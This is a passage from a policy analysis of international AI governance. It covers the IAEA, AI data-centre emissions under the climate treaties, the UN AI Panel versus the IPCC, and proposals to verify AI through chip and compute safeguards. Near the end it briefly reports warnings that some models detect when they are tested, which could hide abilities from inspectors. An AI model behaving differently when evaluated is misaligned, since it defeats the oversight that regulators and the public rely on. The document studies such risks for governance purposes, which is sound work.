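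The NEA's smaller membership probably made these discussions easier, but it left out China and Russia, which both have large nuclear industries. Both belong to the IAEA, whose 2025 report has an annex on a Chinese company's plans for "intelligent" nuclear plants. If the IAEA turns RegLab's results into guidance, it will be following the smaller NEA's lead, as happened between smaller and larger groups with the bans on hazardous waste. The IAEA's part in the project gives it a way to do this, but has not yet led to a joint standard.

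The IAEA's and NEA's work also overlaps in places. RegLab's participants recommended new working groups on AI assurance, although the IAEA already has a task force on safety and trustworthiness. OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* describes a second NEA project that involves regulators. Part of that project deals with benchmarking, which another IAEA task force also covers. The waste is probably small at this stage, but two sets of benchmarks could let a supplier advertise whichever result looked better.

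### Computer security

AI can also help someone attack a nuclear plant that uses no AI. The IAEA has published guidance on computer security at nuclear facilities for years, so it could treat this as a new version of a familiar problem. It held a conference on the subject in Vienna from 11 to 15 May 2026.

VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, organised a panel there on the difficulties AI creates for regulators. The panellists discussed new models that are good at finding flaws in software, and the problem of validating "black box" models whose reasoning is hard to interpret. They wanted designers to build in security from the start and make systems that keep working when a part fails. In a separate session, Mara Zarka of VCDNP argued that commercial AI models could make attacks on nuclear facilities more feasible and possibly more dangerous. She also thought defenders could use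 AI to monitor network traffic and detect malware.

The UN AI Panel's first report covered the same rapid improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws. Its evidence would be useful to nuclear regulators, who know their plants well but have less experience with the newest AI models. The IAEA could pass the evidence on through the technical meetings, workshops and research projects it already runs for member states. No public record shows that it has done so, and the two bodies seem to be working on the problem separately.

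### AI as a tool for inspectors

The IAEA's inspectors collect far more material than they can easily examine by hand. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 seals for 2025. If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, an illustrative interval, the cameras would produce about 74 million pictures a year. If software flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have about 74,000 to examine.

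Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that AI already helps analyse surveillance footage and satellite images. Researchers have also trained neural networks to detect whether someone has removed material from spent fuel. Unlike the AI verification system that the United States proposed for the BWC, these tools support an existing inspectorate. When software raises a false alarm about a nuclear site, an inspector can review the footage, check a seal or measure the material.

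A missed diversion of nuclear material is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a state that wants to hide a diversion will try to make the images look normal. The agency therefore has to know how often its software misses signs of diversion, and have people check some of the images the software does not flag. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), for a meeting held in November, included oversight of the agency's own AI tools and listed AI among the technologies that could undermine safeguards.

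AI cannot replace access to a site. According to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026), Grossi said in September 2026 that inspectors had done no verification work in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant. Better image analysis may help the agency watch such a country from outside, but satellites cannot measure how much enriched uranium is in a storage container.

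The agency also has no authority over the arsenals of nuclear-armed states or the AI in their command systems, which the General Assembly addressed in resolution 80/23. It does not regulate AI models' answers about bomb design, which fall under companies' own limits and, in Europe, the code of practice. Its safeguards still protect against AI-assisted weapons programmes, because even a perfect design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Biology has no equivalent bottleneck, since a laboratory may be able to make a virus from its sequence.

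### Selling nuclear power to AI companies

Under its Statute, the IAEA seeks to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The agency has therefore always promoted a technology whose dangers it also tries to control. AI companies have made this dual role more visible because they need a lot of electricity and can pay for new reactors.

In December 2025 the agency held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 252 organisations registered, including 13 AI and technology companies, 23 nuclear operators, 25 suppliers, 29 regulators and eight non-governmental organisations. Google and Oracle were among the companies represented. Grossi told them that only nuclear energy could meet all their needs. He called the relationship a "structural alliance" and used the slogan "Atoms for Algorithms". In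 September 2026 the agency estimated that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, with the AI boom adding to demand.

Critics of the dual role argue that an organisation cannot be fully objective about the safety of something it wants countries to buy. Governments have accepted this argument domestically. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the IAEA administers, requires its parties to separate their regulators from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

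In his symposium speech, for example, Grossi said that small modular reactors, which companies can install in stages as a data centre grows, could operate close to data-centre campuses because they are smaller and have enhanced safety systems. This may be true of some designs, but national regulators have to judge safety for each reactor and site. When the head of the agency makes the claim in general terms to potential customers, a regulator who disagrees may find it harder to refuse approval.

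The agency can answer that it does not license plants, and that separate departments handle nuclear energy, safety and safeguards. It also states that its nuclear energy publications treat its safety standards as boundary conditions when they address safety. A more political defence is that promoting nuclear technology makes inspections acceptable, since many countries agreed to give up nuclear weapons partly in return for help with civilian technology. This is a fairly strong argument for keeping both roles in one agency, but it doesn't require the agency to court AI companies, because they have no weapons programmes to give up.

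National regulators face similar pressure. *Regulatory sandboxing*, a report from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), links AI in nuclear installations to the government's plans for growth in the industry. The office brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations to discuss four examples of AI from the industry. As a safeguard, an independent team will make any later decisions about AI systems (ONR, 2026). The IAEA could similarly keep the staff who deal with AI companies out of its work on AI safety.

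There is no public evidence that the agency has weakened a safety standard to please AI companies. A more modest concern is that it published its report on deploying AI in plants before the one on safety and security, and that an officer in its nuclear power division was responsible for the deployment report. The safety publication will be a better test of the agency's independence, especially if it sets firm limits on AI in reactor control that suppliers and operators would rather avoid.

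## The UN climate regime and AI's energy use

AI companies now run most of their data centres on whatever electricity the local grid supplies. Coal provides about 30% of data centres' electricity, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). AI therefore affects the climate regime mainly through the fuel that power plants burn. It hardly affects the regime through rules, because the UN climate treaties have no provision on AI and no international AI body can limit emissions. Much of the overlap between AI and the climate regime is therefore not an interaction in Oberthür and Gehring's sense.

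### From electricity to emissions

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly wealthy energy-consuming countries that is separate from the IAEA. It estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. These totals include ordinary uses such as e-mail and video streaming. Electricity use grew by 50% in AI-focused data centres in 2025, compared with 17% in all data centres.

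The projection for 2030 has barely changed from the 945 TWh that the IEA gave a year earlier, partly because shortages of chips and grid connections are slowing construction. Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

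The resulting emissions depend on the power plants. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at 434 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2024. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres to use about 1,200 TWh in 2035, and The Star reports its forecast of 300 million tonnes for that year. Those two figures imply a cleaner average of 250 grams. Applying both averages to the electricity projected for 2030 gives:

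- 950 TWh × 434 grams per kilowatt-hour ≈ 412 million tonnes
- 950 TWh × 250 grams per kilowatt-hour ≈ 238 million tonnes

The higher result is more than France's annual greenhouse gas emissions of roughly 370 million tonnes, and the lower one is about two-thirds of that amount. The difference between the two results is almost as large as all data-centre emissions in 2024.

The 180 million tonnes are still only about 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. The IEA now expects around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. In RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal, its analysts estimate up to 500 million tonnes if AI is adopted rapidly. But the IEA expects emissions to rise until 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation. Its figures also leave out backup generators and, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres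 seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, the manufacture of chips, steel and cement.

### Who accounts for them

Under the Paris Agreement, each country reports an inventory of the emissions on its territory, using IPCC methods. If a power station supplies a data centre through the grid, its emissions appear under electricity generation. If the data centre burns gas in its own generators, the emissions normally appear under commercial buildings. Neither entry shows that the electricity was for AI. When a data centre uses imported power, the emissions appear in the neighbouring country's inventory.

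There are good reasons to keep this system as it is. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever the electricity was used for, and adding a separate AI total to the national one would count the same emissions twice. Where a government caps the power sector's emissions, as the EU does through its carbon market, a new data centre raises the price of allowances and other companies have to emit less.

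However, most countries have no such cap. A government that set its Paris target before the AI boom could find its power stations burning more gas than planned, without knowing how much of the increase came from data centres. Countries already report fuel for international flights and shipping separately from their national totals. They could report data centres' electricity in a similar supplementary table.

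The inventories also don't show where the demand comes from. If a bank in Nairobi uses a model that runs in Virginia, the emissions count toward the US total. Emissions from making the chips are counted in the country where the factory is, and Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones, is not a party to the UNFCCC.

Companies' climate claims follow private standards, most often the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, written by two non-governmental organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It lets companies report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. One uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the other uses the company's contracts for clean power. Suppose a company uses 1 TWh from a grid that emits 434 grams per kilowatt-hour:

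- On the grid average, it reports 434,000 tonnes.
- If it buys certificates for 1 TWh from wind farms that already exist, it can report zero on the contract basis.
- The national inventory is the same in both cases, because the same power stations burn the same fuel.

A contract that pays for a new wind farm is different because the wind farm may replace coal or gas and lower the national figure. Readers often cannot tell from the company's headline number alone which kind of contract it has.

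The EU's AI Act is one of the few AI rules that could improve information about AI's energy use. It requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption. But developers keep these records for regulators, and the climate treaties don't give their parties access to them.

### The climate bodies' work on AI

The UNFCCC's main AI initiative belongs to its Technology Mechanism, which helps developing countries obtain climate technology. *UNFCCC Technology Mechanism Initiative on AI for Climate Action* (Ferraz da Silva, 2026) dates the initiative to June 2023. At COP28, the UN climate conference later that year, governments formally asked the mechanism's policy committee and its technical assistance centre to carry it out. This was almost two years before the General Assembly created its AI bodies, so those bodies cannot have prompted the work.

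The initiative is supposed to promote useful applications and address AI's risks, including its energy consumption. Most of its products concern applications, including two contests for AI projects in developing countries, a 2025 forum in Dar es Salaam with 300 participants and, since April 2026, an online collection of free software. The UNFCCC's workplan for 2024–2027 lists awareness-raising activities on energy use and other risks, such as conference events and attendance at a summer school. A technical paper from July 2025 covers both risks and opportunities, but the UNFCCC's *AI and Climate Action* (2025) introduces it mainly as a guide to how AI can help vulnerable countries. This emphasis suits a body that exists to spread technology, but it also means that no part of the climate regime has the specific task of examining AI's emissions.

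AI was more prominent at COP30, held in Belém in November 2025, but was not a subject of negotiation. techUK, a British trade association, called COP30 the first conference to formally make AI a central theme. Northeast Herald's *COP30 goes high-tech* more precisely places AI in the Action Agenda, the conference's programme of voluntary initiatives, outside the formal talks. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched a training institute at the conference with UNESCO and Brazil's telecoms regulator. techUK also describes plans for a public portal on the emissions and electronic waste of technology companies and countries.

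A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, the Turkish presidency and the ITU launched a pledge specifically on AI. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* covers cleaner power for data centres, responsible purchasing, measurement of environmental impacts and support for climate uses of AI in poorer countries. Governments that sign can also choose from a list of additional commitments. The most useful of these for the climate regime is a public inventory of the energy use and emissions of digital technology, which would eventually include AI and supply much of the information missing from the Paris reports.

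The Antalya AI Pledge creates no new obligations, and its optional commitments have no numerical targets or deadlines, so the ITU (2026) is generous in writing that signatories commit to "measurable actions". The World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title. The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026) quotes a campaigner's concern that companies could use the pledge as a green label without changing what they do. Signatories can review their collective progress at each climate conference from COP32 until 2030.

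Few governments have joined the Antalya AI Pledge so far, though they can sign until COP32. Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) lists 11: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. China and the United States have not signed, and Alibaba is the only large technology company that has. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development also signed, according to HeadTopics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, but its signature does not commit them. Around 80 countries backed another voluntary goal at the same conference, to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035, so a general dislike of pledges does not explain the low number for AI.

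The formal negotiations went badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the presidency's proposed "Antalya pact" because it had no clear language on cutting fossil fuels or increasing finance. Carbon Brief's summary of the negotiations has no heading on AI. A stronger decision on fossil fuels would probably have done more to reduce data-centre emissions than the AI pledge, because it would have addressed the power supply for every user.

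### What the AI bodies do about energy

AI bodies have also taken an interest in energy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the ITU launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. About 60 countries, not including the United States and the United Kingdom, signed a statement that, among other things, welcomed an IEA observatory on AI's energy use. The Antalya pledge cites IEA data, but this is weak evidence that the summit influenced the climate conference. The IEA opened the observatory two months after the summit and published its first large report on AI at the same time, so it must have been studying the subject before the summit.

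The UN's newer AI bodies have contributed less. The UN AI Panel plans a brief on the subject, but the Geneva Dialogue did not take up Guterres' call for renewable power. EnergyPact Foundation's *AI and Energy for Sustainable Digital Development* (2026) summarises a 45-minute session on AI's electricity demand, held at a separate UN forum in Geneva two days after the Dialogue. At COP31, an initiative led by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil published guidance on climate information that cites the Panel's warning that AI systems produce fluent text more easily than accurate text. In the same guidance, the initiative asks AI companies to disclose their energy use, but the reported reference to the Panel does not concern that request.

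The ITU is the most likely channel between AI and climate institutions. It belongs to the Dialogue's joint secretariat, helped to launch the pledge and published guidelines in 2026 for assessing AI's environmental impact. The pledge cites those guidelines and a resolution on AI's environmental sustainability that UNEP's governing assembly adopted in 2025. If governments use the ITU's method for national inventories, that would be a practical case of norm borrowing, but they would still need the underlying data from companies.

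The pledge also gives the AI summits a supporting role in reviewing its progress. The signatories cannot require a summit's host to take on this role, and the next host may have other priorities.

### Savings set against demand

Many supporters of AI argue that it will cut more emissions than it causes. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. These include better control of heating in buildings, more efficient driving and improved fuel mixes for cement. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that this saving equals about 5% of energy-related emissions. A quarter of the potential saving would offset data-centre emissions of 350 million tonnes.

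The estimate assumes that companies and households adopt these applications widely, but the IEA found "no momentum" that would ensure they do. The obstacles it identified include poor access to data, missing infrastructure and skills, and regulation. A year later, Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reported that the energy sector was still struggling to adopt AI while technology companies spent heavily on data centres.

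People may also respond to greater efficiency by using more energy. Self-driving cars, for example, could draw passengers away from public transport. Economic growth could have a larger effect. In the IEA's 2026 analysis, AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but faster growth from AI could also raise energy demand by 1–4%. The two percentages are based on somewhat different measures of energy, so one cannot be subtracted directly from the other, but they are close enough to make any claim about the net effect doubtful. The estimate of 1,400 million tonnes could also be too low, because it leaves out scientific breakthroughs that AI might help to make, such as a much better battery.

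Comparing total savings with total demand can also mislead governments. Software that adjusts a building's heating probably needs far less computing power than the video generators and agents behind much of the recent growth in demand. If so, a country could get most of the savings without most of the new data centres, and the savings would not justify powering those centres with gas. A company that wanted climate credit for emissions its AI had helped users avoid would also have to show what those users would have emitted without it, and HFC-23 producers learned to inflate baselines of this kind.

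Developers' choices about power will have a more immediate effect than these estimates. Because grid connections are slow, some American developers are building gas generators on site. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of this on-site gas capacity to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Legal 500's *COP31* (2026) reports that the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, warned companies against this approach at the pledge's launch. He had no authority to do more, and the United States, where most of them are building, is leaving the climate regime.

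### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. The order, Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), did not by itself end American membership of the UNFCCC. According to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026), the government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, so the United States is still a party in December 2026. It has already left the Paris Agreement, effective 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' earlier notice *United States of America* (2025).

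A government cannot formally withdraw from the IPCC. The IPCC has said that participation is voluntary and open to all members of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". In practice, the United States has stopped attending, paying and nominating authors, though scientists at American institutions still contribute.

Lawyers disagree about whether a US president can withdraw from the UNFCCC unilaterally, because the Senate approved it in 1992. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) quotes Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, who considers it the mainstream view and established practice that a president can. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University regards the question as open because the Supreme Court declined to decide a similar case in 1979. They and other specialists also disagree about whether a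 later president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin.

The withdrawal is a clear case of a leading AI power leaving a forum, but there is little sign that AI was the reason. The climate treaties set no limits on data centres for American companies to escape, and the withdrawal order also covers bodies concerned with cotton, museums and population. The first organisation on its list, the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact, which Google helped to start, is the closest to AI because it encourages large electricity users to match their consumption with clean power hour by hour. The ITU, UNEP and the IEA are not on the list, so the United States can still take part in the bodies that measure AI's energy use or write methods for measuring it.

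China has stayed in the climate treaties but, like the United States, has not signed the AI pledge. Membership alone evidently does not make a leading AI power accept even voluntary commitments on AI, and the regime would probably be little stricter on AI if the United States had not withdrawn.

The loss of information is more serious. The IEA expects the United States to account for by far the largest share of growth in data-centre electricity use, and data centres to make up nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand until 2030. According to Carbon Brief, the United States failed to submit its emissions data in 2025, and withdrawal would formally end its duty to report under the convention. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO thinks outsiders can get close to the official carbon dioxide figures using American energy statistics, but he notes that nothing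 guarantees the government will keep publishing them. Estimates for data centres would be harder to make because they also depend on what companies disclose.

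## Proposals to model AI bodies on the IAEA and the IPCC

Two popular proposals would give AI its own versions of the IPCC and the IAEA, extending norm borrowing to whole institutions. The IPCC relies on a large open literature and the IAEA on a rare material that inspectors can weigh, and AI may lack an equivalent of either. If a government stops reporting its emissions, outside scientists can still estimate them from energy statistics. AI researchers have no comparable fallback, because the companies that build the most capable models hold most of the evidence about them.

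### The IPCC and the UN AI Panel

In 2018 France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, according to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI. Their plan became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which is now linked to the OECD. The UN AI Panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, has the same basic task as the IPCC, assessing published research for governments, but governments have much less control over the result. They have even less control over the International AI Safety Report, which began outside the UN.

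| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Elected bureaus choose authors, largely from lists supplied by governments and observer organisations | The General Assembly appoints 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | A chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate a separate advisory panel |
| Approval of the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Members reach "broad consensus" | The writing team decides; advisers only comment |
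| Frequency | Major assessments every five to seven years | Every year, with optional shorter briefs | Editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Position on policy | "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" | "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Makes no specific policy recommendations |

Governments influence IPCC reports from start to finish. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), they decide whether to prepare a report, agree on its outline, comment on a draft and approve the summary for policymakers. They accept the long chapters without negotiating each sentence. Governments influenced the UN AI Panel mainly by appointing its members, whom the Secretary-General had picked from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members then wrote and approved the first report themselves, and no member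 has to endorse every point in it.

Line-by-line approval by governments can weaken a text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, and how large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, softened its message. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, finds that some of the arguments are scientific and others are diplomatic disputes over sentences that bear on the climate negotiations. A similar procedure for AI would give the American and Chinese governments a say over each sentence about their own countries' companies. The United States voted against appointing the Panel, which could hardly have finished a report in 2026 if it had needed American approval. However, no government has committed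 itself to anything in the Panel's report.

The Panel could still borrow parts of the IPCC's procedure that give governments no veto. The IPCC puts drafts through two rounds of review and later publishes the comments and the authors' responses. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, and authors must set out competing views that have significant scientific support. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the British delegate asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Panel's first report gives the number of meetings the members held but describes no outside review of the draft. In it, the Panel promises wider consultation with external experts afterwards.

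That omission probably reflects a lack of time. The IPCC's two reviews normally take at least 16 weeks together, while the Panel had about three months from its first meeting to its finished report. The IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The UN report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would multiply by about 3.3 in a year and by about 380 in five years. A yearly report would therefore often be out of date on what models can do, and one on the IPCC's schedule would be much further behind.

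The IPCC's principles require its reports and their summaries to be policy-neutral. The General Assembly asked the Panel only to be "non-prescriptive", which is a looser standard, and the difference may matter. The Panel's first report sometimes comes close to breaching even that standard. It calls a shift from moderating content to governing the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required". It also describes a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers and governments as "one promising option", a finding that suits the Panel's interests as a UN body. Government delegates would probably have removed both sentences. External reviewers might have asked for better evidence instead, which would have been more useful.

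Critics of the IPCC model doubt that AI research is ready for it. *International AI Institutions* cites an argument by Roberts that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and that experts agree much less about some AI risks. It also cites Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who point out that climate researchers have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. The Panel's report supports this second criticism, stating that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. A panel that only synthesises existing research cannot correct this.

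### Two assessments of the same risks

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN AI Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list includes China and the UN but not the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the secretariat.

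The two projects have begun to divide the work. Bengio and colleagues focused the 2026 edition on risks from the most capable models and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, partly to complement the Panel. Coverage of those subjects now depends more on the Panel, and governments may reconsider the Panel's future in 2027.

Both projects still cover biological misuse, which Bengio and colleagues list among the main developments of the past year and the Panel lists among the gaps in the evidence. These findings are compatible, because a danger can grow while its size remains uncertain. But a minister who read only the report by Bengio and colleagues could conclude that the danger is growing, while one who read only the Panel's report could conclude that it is too early to act.

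A second assessment is a useful check if it reviews the evidence independently, but the UN AI Panel's independence from the Safety Report is limited. Besides Bengio, two Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel's report cites it repeatedly. If the Panel repeats one of the Safety Report's conclusions, governments learn little about whether that conclusion is correct. Bengio was also the only speaker from outside government and the industry at the Security Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

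Shared members can carry findings between the two groups and prevent needless contradictions. Two reports, in February and July, also shorten the wait for new evidence. The duplication would be more useful if each group answered a few of the same questions separately, stated how confident it was and explained where its answers differed from the other's. At present readers have to make that comparison themselves. There is little sign so far that the two reports have diluted each other, but they have not provided much of a check on each other either.

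### From 2023 to the Nordic proposal

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" go further than scientific advice, because they are modelled on an agency that can inspect. Some are older than the current AI boom. In one of these, Nindler adapted the IAEA's Statute almost word for word, so that his agency would "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity". The idea reached a wide audience in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them.

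*International AI Institutions* sorts proposals from this period into seven institutional models. An "IAEA for AI" can refer to several of these models, because the IAEA sets standards, conducts inspections and spreads technology.

| Model | Older example | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | A commission on frontier AI (Ho and others) |
| Political consensus and norms | G20, climate conferences | An international AI organisation that issues non-binding rules (Erdélyi and Goldsmith) |
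| Coordination of regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | An organisation that certifies countries' AI oversight (Trager and others) |
| Enforcement of limits | IAEA safeguards | An authority for superintelligence (Altman and others) |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board for stability amid AI-driven change (Bremmer and Suleyman) |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A single secure laboratory for advanced AI (Miotti) |
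| Sharing of benefits | IAEA nuclear fuel bank | A collaborative that acquires or builds AI for its members (Ho and others) |

The 2026 proposals come from more senior politicians and ask for less at first. In September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for mandatory tests before companies deploy models, independent audits and joint reporting of serious incidents. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that they also want UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene countries when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the IAEA. More than 20 other countries support the proposal, according to IPS Journal. The proposal does not specify what governments would have to do once convened, which may have attracted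 countries that would reject a binding limit.

In the same month, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued that governments should treat AI as they have treated earlier global dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the Elders, a group of former leaders, when it called for an International AI Safety Agency in 2023. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. A candidate for UN Secretary-General also called for AI rules like those on nuclear weapons (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, Digital Journal, 2026).

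AI companies have asked for agreed limits on the speed of development. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes a three-step plan by Anthropic's chief executive: outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on pace, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who work inside a company resemble resident inspectors, except that the company invites them and could ask them to leave. An agreement to slow down would need firmer checks, because a company that slowed down could lose its lead to a rival that only claimed to.

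### How nuclear safeguards work

IAEA safeguards are meant to detect in time whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, and to deter it from trying. For a state without nuclear weapons that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they work roughly as follows:

1. **Declaration.** The state reports all its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about the plants that handle it.
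2. **Material accounting.** Operators measure what enters, leaves and remains in each part of a plant, and the state reports the results.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors check the records, count and measure material, take samples and maintain cameras and seals. Under an additional protocol they can also visit other places to look for undeclared work.
4. **Referral.** If the state does not resolve a serious discrepancy, the agency's Board of Governors can find it in breach and report it to the Security Council.

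Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but staff measure 590 kg. The missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. But a 1% error in measuring the 8,000 kg would be 80 kg, so the missing 10 kg could be a measurement error. Accounting at a large plant therefore works only alongside cameras, seals and inspectors.

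In 1992 IAEA inspectors in North Korea analysed plutonium samples and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council the following year. The inspections had worked, but governments could not agree on a response that stopped the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

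Proposals for AI usually apply these steps to computing power, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models. For example, Ho and others suggest self-reporting and inspections of large data centres, and Balwit discusses an international register of advanced chips.

| Safeguards step | Counterpart for AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Declare material and plants | Declare chips, data centres and large training runs | Fairly well for big sites, poorly for small or rented ones |
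| Account for material | Track chips by serial number from factory to scrapyard | Well for new chips, less well for those already sold |
| Inspect plants | Check what the chips have been computing | Possible in principle; the tools are mostly unproven |
| Refer breaches to the Security Council | The same, or trade penalties | Poorly, because the leading AI powers have vetoes |

The nuclear analogy is strongest for the supply chain. According to the UN AI Panel, the companies with at least 80% of the world market at their stage of production include ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC for leading-edge manufacturing and Nvidia for chip design. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in solution, because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number.

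The number of chips that matters depends on the rule. Suppose a treaty required approval for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. These figures are illustrative but realistic for recent hardware.

- 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds of work for one chip, or about 2.9 million days
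- 2.9 million days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips running for 100 days

A cluster of 29,000 chips would need tens of megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. But an outside observer could not tell whether the cluster was training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. If a country had a million such chips and lost track of 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could finish the training run in about 290 days.

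More efficient training would gradually undermine the limit. The amount of plutonium a bomb requires changes little, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation required halved every year, about 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model after three years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would cover many more companies and universities.

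The ease of copying models is a greater difficulty for an AI body based on the IAEA. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Material accounting can detect a theft of plutonium because the owner has less of it afterward, but copying a model leaves nothing missing. Controls on compute can therefore address the creation of a model much better than its spread. Lenta.ru reported in October 2026 that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

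Even a complete record of chips and training runs would not show whether a model was dangerous. Both scientific reports warn that some models can detect when they are being tested, so an inspection could miss a hidden ability even if it measured everything else correctly. Inspectors who weigh plutonium do not face this problem, because their presence does not affect its weight.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the Panel, but private companies also run nuclear plants. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then require operators to cooperate. AI companies have more to lose than nuclear operators if an inspector learns their methods, and a leak could spread the capability that inspections are meant to contain. Countries with uranium centrifuges had the same worry, and in the early 1980s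 they agreed to short-notice visits under rules that limited what inspectors saw.

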